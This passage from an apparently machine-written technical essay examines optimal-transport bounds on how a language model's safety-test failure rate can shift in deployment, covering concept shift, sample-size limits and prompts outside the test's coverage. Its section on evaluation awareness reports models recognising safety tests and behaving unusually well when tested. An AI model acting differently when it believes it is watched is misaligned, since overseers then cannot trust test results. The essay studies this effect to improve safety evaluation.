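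For failure rates the circularity is even plainer. The quantity to average is the verdict itself, so the loss is ℓ(u, h(x)) = u, which ignores the output. Then L_ℓ = 1 and L′_ℓ = 0, the covariate term vanishes, and the theorem becomes

R_Q ≤ R_P + C_ε.

This follows because an average of differences cannot exceed the average of their absolute values. It holds for every coupling, including one that pairs prompts at random. The distance between prompts now affects the bound only by determining which prompts are compared. Since C_ε is never smaller than the gap, a developer who has the data for C_ε would do better to compute R_Q − R_P directly.

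One way to avoid the circle is to estimate C_ε on an old batch of labelled traffic and assume it holds for new, unlabelled traffic. This gives a real prediction, but a fragile one, because C_ε can change whenever the plan does, even if g_P and g_Q stay the same.

The better defence is that the decomposition is meant to explain why the error changed. Chen and Xia present their algorithm as a tool for analysing shifts as well as for estimating the bound. If failures rose because users ask about new topics, the developer should add those topics to the test, but this won't help if the cause is that the model behaves differently on the same prompts.

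C_ε is poorly suited to that diagnosis because it mixes the two causes. For a language model, evaluators can separate them better by replaying deployment prompts under test conditions and scoring the responses. Suppose the failure rate is 2% on the test, 3% in the replay and 7% in deployment. The change in prompts then accounts for 1 percentage point and the change in conditions for 4. These numbers are the two brackets in the first equation of this section, so they add up exactly to the gap. The replay also supplies g_P at prompts that weren't in the test. Most supervised learning doesn't allow such a replay, because labels come from the world and nobody can observe what label a deployment input would have had in the source.

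### The entanglement bound

Koç, Soen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation and Entanglement*, arrive at a similar bound by pairing a model's outputs instead of its inputs:

target error ≤ source error + W_1(source outputs, target outputs) + entanglement.

They measure the distance between two outputs with the loss itself, so the bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the model. However, the loss must be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, which rules out cross-entropy. Entanglement is the average distance between the label distributions corresponding to paired outputs, under the optimal pairing for W_1. The proof uses the same gluing step as Chen and Xia's.

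Because there is no entropy term, both added terms are zero when nothing has changed. But entanglement can be positive even when no prompt's label has changed, so it doesn't measure concept shift alone. For example, suppose a filter outputs 0.2 for two kinds of prompt, one always harmful and the other never. The test contains equal numbers of each, while users send only the harmful kind. Every prompt keeps its label and the outputs are identical, so W_1 between outputs is zero even though the filter's average absolute error rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Among prompts with an output of 0.2, the harmful share rises from 0.5 to 1, so the entanglement is 0.5.

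Koç and colleagues introduced the term to explain why a popular approach to domain adaptation often fails. The approach trains a model so that its outputs on source and target data have similar distributions. Without target labels, training can pull together examples from different classes, which lowers W_1 and raises entanglement. Koç and colleagues trained image classifiers this way, then used the target labels to estimate every term. They measured error as the average distance between output and label, which can exceed 1.

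| Source → target | Source error + W_1 | With entanglement added | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → postal digits, convolutional network | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Same data, fully connected network | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Handwritten digits → digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Portraits before 1974 → portraits after 1974 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
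| Photographs → corrupted photographs | 0.77 | 1.35 | 1.13 |

In five of the six cases, the part of the bound that one can compute without target labels is lower than the actual target error. Adding the entanglement term gives a valid upper bound in all six, but computing that term requires target labels, and anyone who has those can measure the target error directly.

These models were trained to make W_1 small, and a small W_1 is least informative in that case. An ordinary safety evaluation does not train the model this way, but a developer who picks test prompts by minimising their embedding distance to user traffic runs a related risk, because that distance will fall whether or not the outcomes match. In the follow-up paper *Incorporating Importance Weighting in Optimal Transport Based Domain Alignment*, Koç, Soen and colleagues show that reweighting the source examples can tighten such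 bounds where source and target features overlap.

### Concept shift in language models

A language model's response depends on the user's latest message, the earlier conversation, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the available tools. If x is only the latest message, a difference in any of the other three between test and deployment changes g. A request that the model refuses at the start of a conversation may succeed after twenty friendly exchanges, even though its embedding is the same.

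A developer can turn some of this concept shift into covariate shift by embedding everything the model reads. But in a long input, one sentence may barely move the embedding and still greatly change the response, so the bound then requires a large L. No choice of x captures an update to the model or a new judge.

Changing the judge alone can noticeably change the measured result. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 open models and scored compliance using both a language model judge and a keyword rule. When the requests came with a notice that a grader would assess the response, average compliance was 13.2% under the language model judge and 17.4% under the keyword rule. A team that switched between these judges after testing would measure a difference of about 4 percentage points in deployment, even if the prompts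 and the model stayed the same.

### When a model recognises a test

The model may also detect that it is in a safety test and respond differently, which is a source of concept shift that most machine learning problems lack.

Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The deployment transcripts came from public sources, so scores on a company's own traffic could differ.

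Recognising a test matters for the bound only if it changes the model's behaviour, which Li and colleagues did not measure. There is some evidence that it does. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, the 2025 model recognised many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved "unusually well" afterwards. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the measured R_P is too low as a guide to deployment.

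Nayan and colleagues tested the effect of framing more directly by keeping the harmful requests fixed and changing only the text around them. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests and 13.2% with a notice about a grader. Noise in the set-up does not explain the drop, because the measured difference on byte-identical harmless control prompts was close to zero. But telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance even more, to 12.2%. The models were therefore not simply more careful when told of a test, and the experiment does not settle whether failures would rise or fall in deployment. The effects also varied widely between models. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect, and in one model a hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 percentage points.

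A distance between prompts can be zero despite such an effect, as the grader notice illustrates. Suppose a developer adds the notice to every test request but embeds only the request itself, and users then send the same requests without the notice. P and Q are identical, so W_1 and S_ε are both zero. With the averages from Nayan and colleagues, compliance would still rise from 13.2% in testing to 18.0% after deployment, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. OT_ε would be positive, but only because of its usual offset, which would be the same if the notice had no effect.

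A better transport formula can't fix this, because every transport distance is calculated from P and Q alone. P and Q could be the same whether the model behaves as it did in the test or fails on every deployment prompt.

If the cue is in the embedded text, the distance can reflect it. One could also measure distance in the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier on those activations could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But separating the two kinds of prompt does not measure how much the failure rate differs between them. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of recognition, behaviour and internal representation across models, and only 1 of 15 correlations was significant. They conclude that no single awareness score is a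 reliable proxy for safety in deployment.

Replaying real user prompts in the test environment can isolate the effect of environmental cues, such as an artificial system prompt or fake tools. If the failure rate is lower in the replay than in deployment, something about the test conditions is suppressing failures, though not necessarily the model's recognition that it is being tested. The replay omits cues in the wording of the test prompts, so their effect is counted in the part of the gap attributed to the change in prompts.

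## Can the distance be estimated from finite samples?

A developer has only samples from P and Q, namely a list of test prompts and some of the prompts users have sent. The plug-in estimate computes the distance between these two samples as if they were the full distributions. In a space with many dimensions, this estimate can be large even when P and Q are identical, and it then shrinks very slowly as the samples grow.

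The results below assume n independent draws from P and n from Q. Prompts written from shared templates are not independent, and the last part of this section covers them.

### Why plain transport needs so many prompts

Suppose nothing has changed after deployment, and P and Q are both uniform on a ten-dimensional box with sides of length 1, whose opposite faces are joined so that it has no edges. The true W_1 is then zero. With 1,000 prompts on each side, every deployment prompt has to move to some test prompt, and the nearest one is about 0.43 away on average. The plug-in estimate therefore averages at least 0.43, almost half the 0.90 that pairing the prompts at random would give. With a million prompts on each side, the nearest test prompt is still 0.22 away on average.

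This happens because a ball of radius r in d dimensions has a volume proportional to r^d, so n balls can cover the box only if r is at least of order n^(−1/d). Halving the gaps takes 2^d times as many prompts, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions, 1,024 times in ten and about 10^21 times in seventy. González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme (2026), in *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport*, give n^(−1/d) as the general rate at which the plug-in error of plain transport falls.

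For squared distances on a d-dimensional cube with d > 4, the plug-in estimator's worst-case error is of order n^(−2/d). Groppe and Hundrieser cite a proof by Manole and Niles-Weed that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

The d in these rates can be the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the number of coordinates in the embedding. If the number of balls of radius r needed to cover a distribution's support grows like r^(−α) as r shrinks, its intrinsic dimension is α. A curve in a space of 768 coordinates, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1. Only the intrinsic dimension of the simpler distribution matters, a property Groppe and Hundrieser call lower complexity adaptation. A narrow safety test could therefore be easy to compare even with very varied traffic.

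In the extreme case, the developer treats the test as a fixed list of N prompts and defines P as the uniform distribution on that list. P is then known exactly, and the error from sampling Q falls like 1/√n in any dimension. However, if the list has 1,000 prompts and the traffic fills the ten-dimensional box, the true W_1 is now at least about 0.43, because deployment prompts are that far from the nearest prompt on the list. The bound on the failure rate is therefore as loose as before, even though the estimate of W_1 is accurate.

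### What regularisation changes

Gaps between sample points affect the entropic plan less because it spreads each prompt's weight over many neighbours. Its transport cost therefore depends on averages over many pairs rather than on the nearest prompt.

González-Sanz and colleagues prove two limits for distributions with bounded support. One is on the bias, the difference between the average plug-in estimate and the true OT_ε. When the cost is a distance, the bias is at most a constant times

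ε^(−α/2) / √n

for small ε and any α above the smaller of the two intrinsic dimensions. The other is on the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one pair of samples to another. It is at most 4 × (maximum cost)² / n, whatever the dimension and whatever ε. If distances are at most 2 and n is 10,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.04. The trouble in high dimensions therefore comes from the bias.

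The factor ε^(−α/2) comes from a covering argument. Let ρ(x, y) be the density of the entropic plan relative to the independent coupling, so that ρ = 1 everywhere if the plan pairs prompts at random. The squared bias is at most a constant times the variance of ρ, divided by n. For fixed y, moving x by ε changes ρ by a factor of at most e², so on the ball of radius ε around x, ρ is at least e^(−2) times its value at x. Since ρ averages 1 over P for each y, its value at x cannot exceed e² divided by the probability of that ball. If about ε^(−α) balls cover the support, a typical ball has probability about ε^α. The variance of ρ is then at most of order ε^(−α), and taking the square root gives the factor ε^(−α/2).

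These results refine earlier ones, most of which Groppe and Hundrieser review. Genevay and colleagues proved the first 1/√n rate for entropic transport, but for squared distances their constant includes exp(D²/ε), where D is the diameter of the space. This factor is e^40 when D = 2 and ε = 0.1. Mena and Niles-Weed, and later Chizat and colleagues, replaced the exponential with a power of 1/ε. Rigollet and Stromme proved a bound for any bounded cost that does not depend on the dimension but includes a factor of exp(maximum cost/ε).

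Stromme's 2023 paper already had the rate ε^(−α/2)/√n, and the 2026 result matches it for entropic transport without improving it. The new variance bound, unlike Stromme's, doesn't depend on ε. The 2026 result also gives a second bound on the bias, which falls like 1/n and has a factor of ε^(−(4d+2)) where Stromme had ε^(−(9d+6)). This second bound needs stronger assumptions, including convex supports. With d = 10, ε = 0.5 and all other constants set to one, it becomes the tighter of the two bounds only beyond about 2×10^22 prompts.

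For a fixed ε, the random variation in the estimate shrinks like 1/√n except in degenerate cases, even when the bias falls faster. This follows from the central limit theorems in González-Sanz, Eckstein and Nutz (2025), *Sparse Regularized Optimal Transport without Curse of Dimensionality*.

### What a larger ε costs

At this rate, a larger ε reduces the number of prompts needed to keep the bias small. If α = 10 and the constant is one, a bias of at most 0.05 requires n = 400 × ε^(−10) prompts in each sample. This α is illustrative and was not measured from prompt embeddings.

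The larger ε also changes the quantity being estimated. The size of this change can be calculated for the ten-dimensional box, because its entropic plan has a simple form when P = Q. Under that plan, the density of a deployment prompt y given a test prompt x is proportional to exp(−distance/ε). The last two columns of the table give the true values when P = Q, so they contain no sampling error.

| ε | Prompts per sample for a bias of 0.05 | Plan cost at zero shift | OT_ε at zero shift |
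|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4×10^22 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 4×10^12 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 4×10^9 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 4×10^5 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the required sample size by a factor of ten million. But at ε = 0.5 the plan is almost the independent coupling, so OT_ε is almost the average distance between random pairs, which is 0.90. With L = 0.5, a developer who knew OT_ε exactly would have to allow for a change of 44 percentage points in the failure rate even with no shift. This offset was already a problem in the toy case with two prompts, and in ten dimensions it takes up nearly the whole scale.

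The sample sizes are upper limits. The theorem guarantees that the bias is no larger than the stated rate times a constant, and the actual bias on a given set of prompts may be far smaller. The sample sizes also treat the constant as one, which it is not. If distances are at most 2, one factor in the proof is about 29, which alone would multiply the sample sizes by more than 800.

Other theorems sometimes give smaller sample sizes. Groppe and Hundrieser prove a bound for Lipschitz costs that matches the one for plain transport and doesn't depend on ε. With constants set to one, it gives 20^10, or about 10^13, prompts, far fewer than the first row of the table. For ε = 0.5 and distances of at most 2, Rigollet and Stromme's bound gives about 1.2 million prompts in any dimension. That is more than the table's figure when α = 10, but far fewer when α = 70.

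W_1 itself is still hard to estimate. To approach it, the developer has to reduce ε as the sample grows, and González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme work out the best schedule their limits allow. The error then falls like n^(−1/(α+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For α = 10, an error of 0.05 requires about 4×10^15 prompts. Entropic transport avoids the curse of dimensionality only when ε is fixed, and the quantity being estimated is then larger than W_1.

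### An upper limit that holds in any dimension

A safety bound only requires a number that is unlikely to be below W_1, even if that number is not an accurate estimate. The plug-in estimate is well suited to this because it is biased upward.

By duality, some function f with Lipschitz constant 1 satisfies E_Q[f] − E_P[f] = W_1(P, Q). For random samples from P and Q, the difference between the two sample averages of f equals W_1(P, Q) on average. The distance between the samples is the maximum of this difference over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, so its average is at least W_1(P, Q). This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the same reasoning shows that the plug-in estimate of OT_ε is, on average, at least the true value.

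A single pair of samples could still give an unusually low estimate, so the developer needs a margin. Each test prompt has weight 1/n. If we replace one test prompt with another, rerouting that weight changes the average distance by at most D/n, where D is the largest possible distance between two prompts. The same holds for a deployment prompt. By McDiarmid's inequality, which Chen and Xia also use, a quantity that depends on independent draws is unlikely to be far from its average if no single draw can change it by much. Here, each of the 2n independent draws can change the estimate by at most D/n, so the probability that the estimate is t or more below its average is at most exp(−n t²/D²).

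Setting that probability to δ and solving for t gives the margin. Since the plan cost between the samples is never below their W_1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

W_1(P, Q) ≤ sample plan cost + D × √(ln(1/δ)/n).

With D = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.035. Suppose the sample plan cost is 0.40 and L = 0.5. Then, with 95% confidence, the failure rate can change by at most 0.5 × (0.40 + 0.035), or about 22 percentage points. The test failure rate R_P is also an estimate, so it needs its own margin.

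The dimension and ε do not appear in the margin. The developer can try several values of ε and keep the lowest plan cost without weakening the guarantee, because each of those costs is at least the W_1 between the samples. If the samples are small enough for an exact solver, that W_1 is the best choice. If the developer tries several embeddings and keeps the smallest distance, they have to divide δ among the embeddings, because each has its own W_1 and its own chance of an unlucky sample.

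The limit is valid in any dimension, but it can be very loose. In the ten-dimensional box with 10,000 prompts in each sample and no shift, the sample W_1 averages at least 0.34, so the upper limit would typically be about 0.37 or more. More data shrinks the margin quickly but hardly changes the sample W_1. A developer can gauge the sampling error by splitting the test prompts at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them. If that distance is almost as large as the distance between the test and deployment prompts, most of the reported shift may be sampling error.

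Measuring distance on a few chosen features instead of the whole embedding can reduce the bias. In two or three dimensions, samples of ordinary size are enough. But the Lipschitz condition must then hold for those features, so two prompts with the same features must have the same probability of failure. The features would have to be chosen very well to separate a harmful request from its harmless near-copy.

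### The Chen–Xia debiased estimator

Chen and Xia try to remove the upward bias instead of living with it. They split each sample at random into two halves, P′ and P″ for the test prompts and Q′ and Q″ for the deployment prompts. Their estimate is the square root of the absolute value of

½ OT_ε(P′,Q′)² + ½ OT_ε(P″,Q″)² − ½ OT_ε(P′,P″)² − ½ OT_ε(Q′,Q″)².

The first two terms contain both the shift and the sampling error. The last two compare halves of the same sample, so they contain only sampling error. The Sinkhorn divergence also subtracts self-costs, but it computes them by comparing each sample with itself. At ε = 0 these self-costs are zero and remove no sampling error, so Chen and Xia need separate halves.

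They subtract squares because, in high-dimensional space, random differences between prompts are nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction of shift, so the two combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. If sampling error alone contributes a distance of 10 and the shift is 1, the measured distance is √101, or about 10.05. Subtracting 10² from its square recovers the shift of 1. The correction is sensitive to small errors, though. If the measured distance is too low by 0.02, the estimated shift drops from 1 to about 0.77.

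Chen and Xia tested the estimator on standard normal distributions, with ε = 0.001. When both samples came from the same distribution, the plug-in estimate rose steeply with the dimension, and much larger samples barely reduced it. They then fixed the dimension at 70 and shifted one distribution by a known amount, which equals the true W_1. The plug-in estimate was far too high, while the debiased estimate stayed close to the truth throughout.

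The formula works best in this case because every point moves by the same amount in the same direction. User traffic more often changes in its mix of topics. Suppose there are two topics whose centres are 1 apart, and the space has so many dimensions that any two prompts on the same topic are also 1 apart. If 1% of the traffic switches topic, the true W_1 is 0.01. Ignoring chance differences in the topic mix, two samples from the same distribution are 1 apart, and the test and deployment samples are 0.99 + 0.01 × √2 = 1.004 apart. The formula takes the square root of the difference between the squares of these distances, which gives 0.09, nine times the true value.

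#### What the guarantee requires

Chen and Xia prove that for any tolerance t, the probability of an error larger than t falls exponentially with the sample size once the samples are large enough. The proof covers only ε = 0, but they use positive values of ε in practice.

This matters because for a positive ε the estimator does not converge to OT_ε. With unlimited data, P′ and P″ both become P, and the estimate tends to the square root of the absolute value of

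OT_ε(P,Q)² − ½ OT_ε(P,P)² − ½ OT_ε(Q,Q)².

The self-costs are positive, so the limit is generally a different number. In the toy case with ε = 0.5, it is 0.36, while W_1 is 0.20 and OT_ε is 0.45. In the rare-failure case, where 1% of the traffic moves a distance of 1, W_1 and OT_ε are both 0.0100, but at ε = 0.2 the estimator tends to 0.0063, and more data would not correct the difference.

Chen and Xia support their choice of ε = 0.2 for real data by reporting that their estimates barely depend on ε. When they varied ε from 0.001 to 0.2 on an image data set of coloured digits, the covariate-shift estimate had a coefficient of variation of only about 1%. The larger ε also cut the running time from 15 seconds to 7. But this was one data set, and an estimate can be wrong even if it barely changes with ε.

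How large a sample counts as "large enough" depends on the dimension d. For each half-sample, the proof uses a lemma by Bolley and colleagues with a tolerance of at most t/2, so n must exceed at least a constant times (t/2)^(−(d′+2)), where d′ is any number above d. For t = 0.05, this power is more than 40^12, or about 2×10^19, in ten dimensions and more than 10^115 in 70 dimensions. The theorem therefore offers no support for the accuracy seen in the 70-dimensional test.

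The proof also does not show that debiasing helps. It requires each of the four half-samples to be within a small distance of the distribution it came from. By the triangle inequality, the ordinary plug-in W_1 would then be accurate too, with an error of at most twice that distance. The evidence that debiasing improves on the plug-in estimate is therefore experimental.

#### Why debiasing is unsafe in a bound

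An estimator that aims at the truth will sometimes fall below it, and a safety bound cannot allow that without a margin. The rare-failure case shows how badly this can go. Let each half of the deployment sample contain m prompts, of which k′ and k″ are at 1 and the rest are at 0 with the test prompts. At ε = 0, the four distances are k′/m, k″/m, 0 and |k′ − k″|/m, and the formula simplifies to

estimate = √(k′ × k″) / m.

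The plug-in estimate for the full sample is the arithmetic mean of k′/m and k″/m, which is correct on average here. The debiased estimate is their geometric mean, which is never larger, so it is too low on average. It is exactly zero if either half contains no shifted prompt, which happens about 60% of the time with 200 deployment prompts.

The debiased estimate can still help a developer judge whether a large plug-in distance is mostly sampling error, but the bound should use the one-sided limit.

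#### Estimating the concept-shift term

Chen and Xia estimate their concept-shift term C_ε by averaging the difference between observed labels over the plug-in plan. They argue that high dimension distorts the distances much more than the plan itself. Their supporting lemma bounds the plan's error in terms of W_1(P, P̂) and W_1(Q, Q̂), where P̂ and Q̂ are the empirical distributions. These distances fall like n^(−1/d), so the bound also shrinks slowly in high dimension.

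Random labels bias the estimate upward. Suppose every prompt has a 2% chance of failure both before and after deployment. The true C_ε is then zero, but two independent verdicts differ with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, so the estimate would be about 0.039, almost twice the failure rate. Chen and Xia prove that this bias cannot exceed the sum of the two root-mean-square label noises, which is 0.28 in this example. Sampling several responses per prompt and comparing the failure frequencies would reduce the bias.

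### Prompts written from shared templates

Safety tests often contain many prompts built from one template, such as the same request with different chemicals filled in. These prompts aren't independent draws from all the ways a user might ask, so 10,000 of them can hold much less information than 10,000 separately written prompts.

The one-sided limit extends to this case if the templates themselves are independent draws from a wider population. Suppose 10,000 test prompts come from 50 templates with 200 prompts each. Replacing one template changes 2% of the test sample at once, so it can change the estimate by D/50 instead of D/10,000. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to whole templates, with G templates of equal size and n independent deployment prompts, gives a margin of

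D × √(½ ln(1/δ) × (1/G + 1/n)).

For D = 2 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.35, ten times the earlier figure. Writing new templates would reduce it, but filling in more blanks in the same templates would leave it almost unchanged. The plug-in estimate is still biased upward, because that result only requires the sample averages to be correct on average.

The developer can also treat the 50 templates as fixed and define P as the distribution of prompts they generate. If the prompts within each template are independent, the margin returns to 0.035. But R_P then measures failures only on prompts from those 50 templates, and W_1 must be the full distance from that distribution to the user traffic. The developer must use the same definition of P for both R_P and W_1.

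Templates also interfere with debiasing. A random split puts prompts from the same template in both halves of the test sample, so the halves look very similar. The formula then subtracts too little sampling error and can indicate a shift when there is none. Assigning whole templates to one half or the other avoids this, but leaves only 25 templates in each.

Deployment prompts have the same problem when one person or automated script sends many similar requests. The developer can group prompts by account and replace 1/n in the margin with the sum of the accounts' squared shares of the sample. An account that sent 10% of the sample adds 0.01 to that sum, which alone makes the margin at least 0.24. Sampling one prompt per account would remove this effect, but Q would then give each account equal weight, and R_Q would no longer be the failure rate over all traffic.

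## What does the distance mean for prompts unlike anything in the test set?

Some deployment prompts resemble nothing in the test. Users may write in a language that the test left out, or hide a request in a cipher. Q then has support where P has none. A transport distance still gives a number, while several better-known measures no longer give a useful one. But the distance doesn't measure how the model responds to the new prompts.

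### Measures that break down without overlap

The usual correction for a change in prompts is importance weighting, which multiplies each test result by Q(x)/P(x) before averaging, so that each prompt counts in proportion to how often users send it. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains that this method works when the test covers everything users send and can fail otherwise.

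Where P is zero, the weight is infinite, as Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) point out in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. This problem is easy to miss because the test contains no prompts from there, so no infinite weight appears in the calculation. Suppose 95% of the traffic lies within the test's support and fails 2% of the time, while the other 5% lies outside it and always fails. The true failure rate is 6.9%, but the weighted average is 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%, as if the novel prompts never failed. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives 2%, as if the novel prompts failed as often as the rest.

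The relative entropy of Q with respect to P, which is the average of log[Q(x)/P(x)] over Q, is infinite if any traffic falls outside P's support, so it is the same for a mismatch of 0.1% as for a complete one. Total variation differs between those two cases, but it equals 1 whenever the supports are disjoint, however far apart they are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel line segments. At every positive separation, relative entropy is infinite, total variation is 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their equal mixture, is log 2. Only W_1 equals the separation and shrinks to zero as the segments meet.

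Kernel distances also stay finite. They compare the average similarity between points in the same distribution with the average similarity between points in different distributions, using a function called a kernel to measure similarity. The table takes the formula used by Feydy and colleagues and applies it to the simplest case, where all test prompts are at one point and all deployment prompts are at another.

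| Separation | Relative entropy | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Gaussian kernel, width 0.2 | Energy kernel | W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | infinite | 1 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 1 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | infinite | 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Gaussian kernel levels off with distance, so it hardly separates a strange prompt from a very strange one. The energy kernel, which gives the large-ε limit of S_ε, keeps growing. With either kernel, a small group's contribution scales with the square of its share, as in the rare-failure case.

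*VERaiPHY* (2026), a paper on validating AI in physics, describes Wasserstein distances as still meaningful when the distributions' supports do not overlap, which is true of them as measures of distance.

### The entropy term in OT_ε

OT_ε is finite even when P and Q have disjoint supports, although it also contains a relative entropy. Its entropy term compares the plan with the independent coupling rather than P with Q. Both couplings pair test prompts with deployment prompts, and the plan puts no weight on any set of pairs that has probability zero under the independent coupling.

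In the toy case, P and Q have disjoint supports, so the relative entropy of Q with respect to P is infinite, but the relative entropy of the plan at ε = 0.5 is 0.24. For embeddings of length 1, the plan's relative entropy is at most 2/ε, because OT_ε never exceeds the average distance between random pairs, which is at most 2.

A small entropy term therefore doesn't show that the test and deployment prompts overlap. If all test prompts are at one point and all deployment prompts are at another, only one coupling exists, and the entropy term is zero however far apart the points are.

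### What the test leaves open

Chen and Xia prove a lemma showing that the distance can be defined even when the test is uninformative. Data from P determine g only up to sets of prompts that have probability zero under P. If Q's support extends beyond P's, g can take any value between 0 and 1 on the extra region without contradicting any possible test data. Changing g there changes its average over Q, so Chen and Xia call that average arbitrary.

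A language model's failure probability on a prompt outside the test is "arbitrary" only in the sense that, by the lemma, it can't be learned from the test results alone. The model does have such a probability, and anyone can estimate it by sending the prompt several times. Support mismatch in this sense is very common. If the developer treats the test as a fixed list of prompts, every deployment prompt whose embedding differs from that of every test prompt is outside the support, including light paraphrases.

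Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar argument about safety tests that find no failures. Zero failures in 520 independent prompts give a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on R_P. The same result gives no upper limit on R_Q unless some assumption links the two distributions, because the failures could all come from kinds of prompts that the test rarely includes but users send constantly.

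A test distribution that barely covers a region is little better than one that leaves it out. Suppose the model fails on every prompt in a region A and nowhere else, and A has probability 0.1% under the test distribution and 90% in deployment. A test of 520 prompts then produces no failures 59% of the time, although R_Q is 90%. The supports can overlap completely in this example, and the importance weight in A is finite, at 900, but the test contains on average only about half a prompt from A to apply it to.

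### The Lipschitz condition as the link

The Lipschitz condition is the kind of assumption Kaur asks for, since it limits how much a novel prompt's failure probability can differ from that of a tested one. Suppose the tested prompt fails 2% of the time and L = 2. A novel prompt at a distance of 0.05 can fail at most 12% of the time, and one at 0.3 at most 62%. At a distance of 0.49 or more, a novel prompt can have any failure probability.

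Khan and colleagues work out what can be concluded under this assumption. They study off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new rule for choosing actions would do, using data collected under an old rule. For example, a news site's old rule may never have shown certain articles to certain readers. They split the new rule's performance into a part that the old data cover and a part that the data do not, much as user traffic can be split into covered and novel prompts.

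If outcomes are only known to lie between 0 and 1, the average outcome on novel prompts could be anywhere in that range. The resulting limits on the overall failure rate are called Manski bounds, and they are 5 percentage points apart when 5% of prompts are novel. Adding the Lipschitz condition gives the prompt-by-prompt limit derived earlier, which is the lowest of the limits implied by the tested prompts. Khan and colleagues add three facts about this limit.

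- The nearest tested prompt need not give the tightest limit. With L = 0.5, a tested prompt at distance 0.1 that fails 30% of the time gives a limit of 35%. One at distance 0.5 that fails 2% of the time gives 27%.
- Novel prompts do not tighten each other's limits. By the triangle inequality, going through another unscored prompt never gives a better limit than going straight to a tested one. A thousand similar novel prompts are as uncertain as one.
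- Within the tested region, unlimited data would not help. Even someone who knew g exactly there could not improve on these limits without assuming more than L.

The developer cannot tell from the distance whether the assumption holds. Even if L = 2 is correct for two models that never fail on the test, one might never fail on prompts more than 0.5 away from the test while the other always fails on them. As with concept shift, W_1 is the same in both cases. It measures how far the developer is extrapolating, and the developer can learn which model they have only from its responses to the novel prompts.

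Test results can at least refute a value of L. Khan and colleagues tried this on a yeast data set with known answers. With 1,000 observations, the fitted outcome function satisfied the condition with L = 2 in every repetition. With 10,000, it broke the condition in 89% of them. A developer who had only the smaller sample would have accepted an L that was probably too small. The check also covers only the tested region, while the bound requires L to hold between that region and the new prompts.

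They also stress that L is specific to a particular distance, which researchers should choose using knowledge of the subject. An embedding might place all ciphered text in one small cluster, with harmless and harmful messages close together. A developer who tested a few harmless ciphers would then measure only a short distance to the harmful ones.

### Capping the cost at total failure

Once L × distance exceeds 1, the capped cost introduced with the duality theorem removes the excess:

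|R_Q − R_P| ≤ average of min(1, L × d(X, Y)) over any coupling.

Suppose a plan matches 95% of the traffic with test prompts at a distance of 0.05, and the remaining 5% is novel, at a distance of 1.2. With L = 2, the contributions are:

| | Share | L × distance | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Novel prompts | 0.05 | 2.40 | 0.120 | 0.050 |
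| Total | 1 | | 0.215 | 0.145 |

Without the cap, 5% of the traffic accounts for a change of 12 percentage points. The cap reduces this to 5 points, the change if every novel prompt went from never failing to always failing. Moving those prompts farther from the test set doesn't increase it.

The cap has to apply to each pair, because the total here is 0.215, already below 1, and capping it would change nothing. Minimising the capped cost directly can also give a lower value than capping the distances in an existing plan. Let P be spread equally over 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and Q over 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, again with L = 2. Moving every prompt by 0.4 is optimal for W_1, and so is leaving the two shared prompts in place and moving the third by 1.2. The capped cost is 0.80 for the first plan and 0.33 for the second.

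In this example the capped cost equals the total variation, which it can never exceed. *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (2022) describes total variation as W_1 for a distance that is 0 between identical points and 1 between any others, and min(1, L × distance) is never larger than this 0-or-1 distance. As L grows, the capped bound rises towards total variation, which is 1 when the supports are disjoint. In that case, a developer who is unwilling to assume any smoothness has only a vacuous bound.

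#### Outliers and the capped cost

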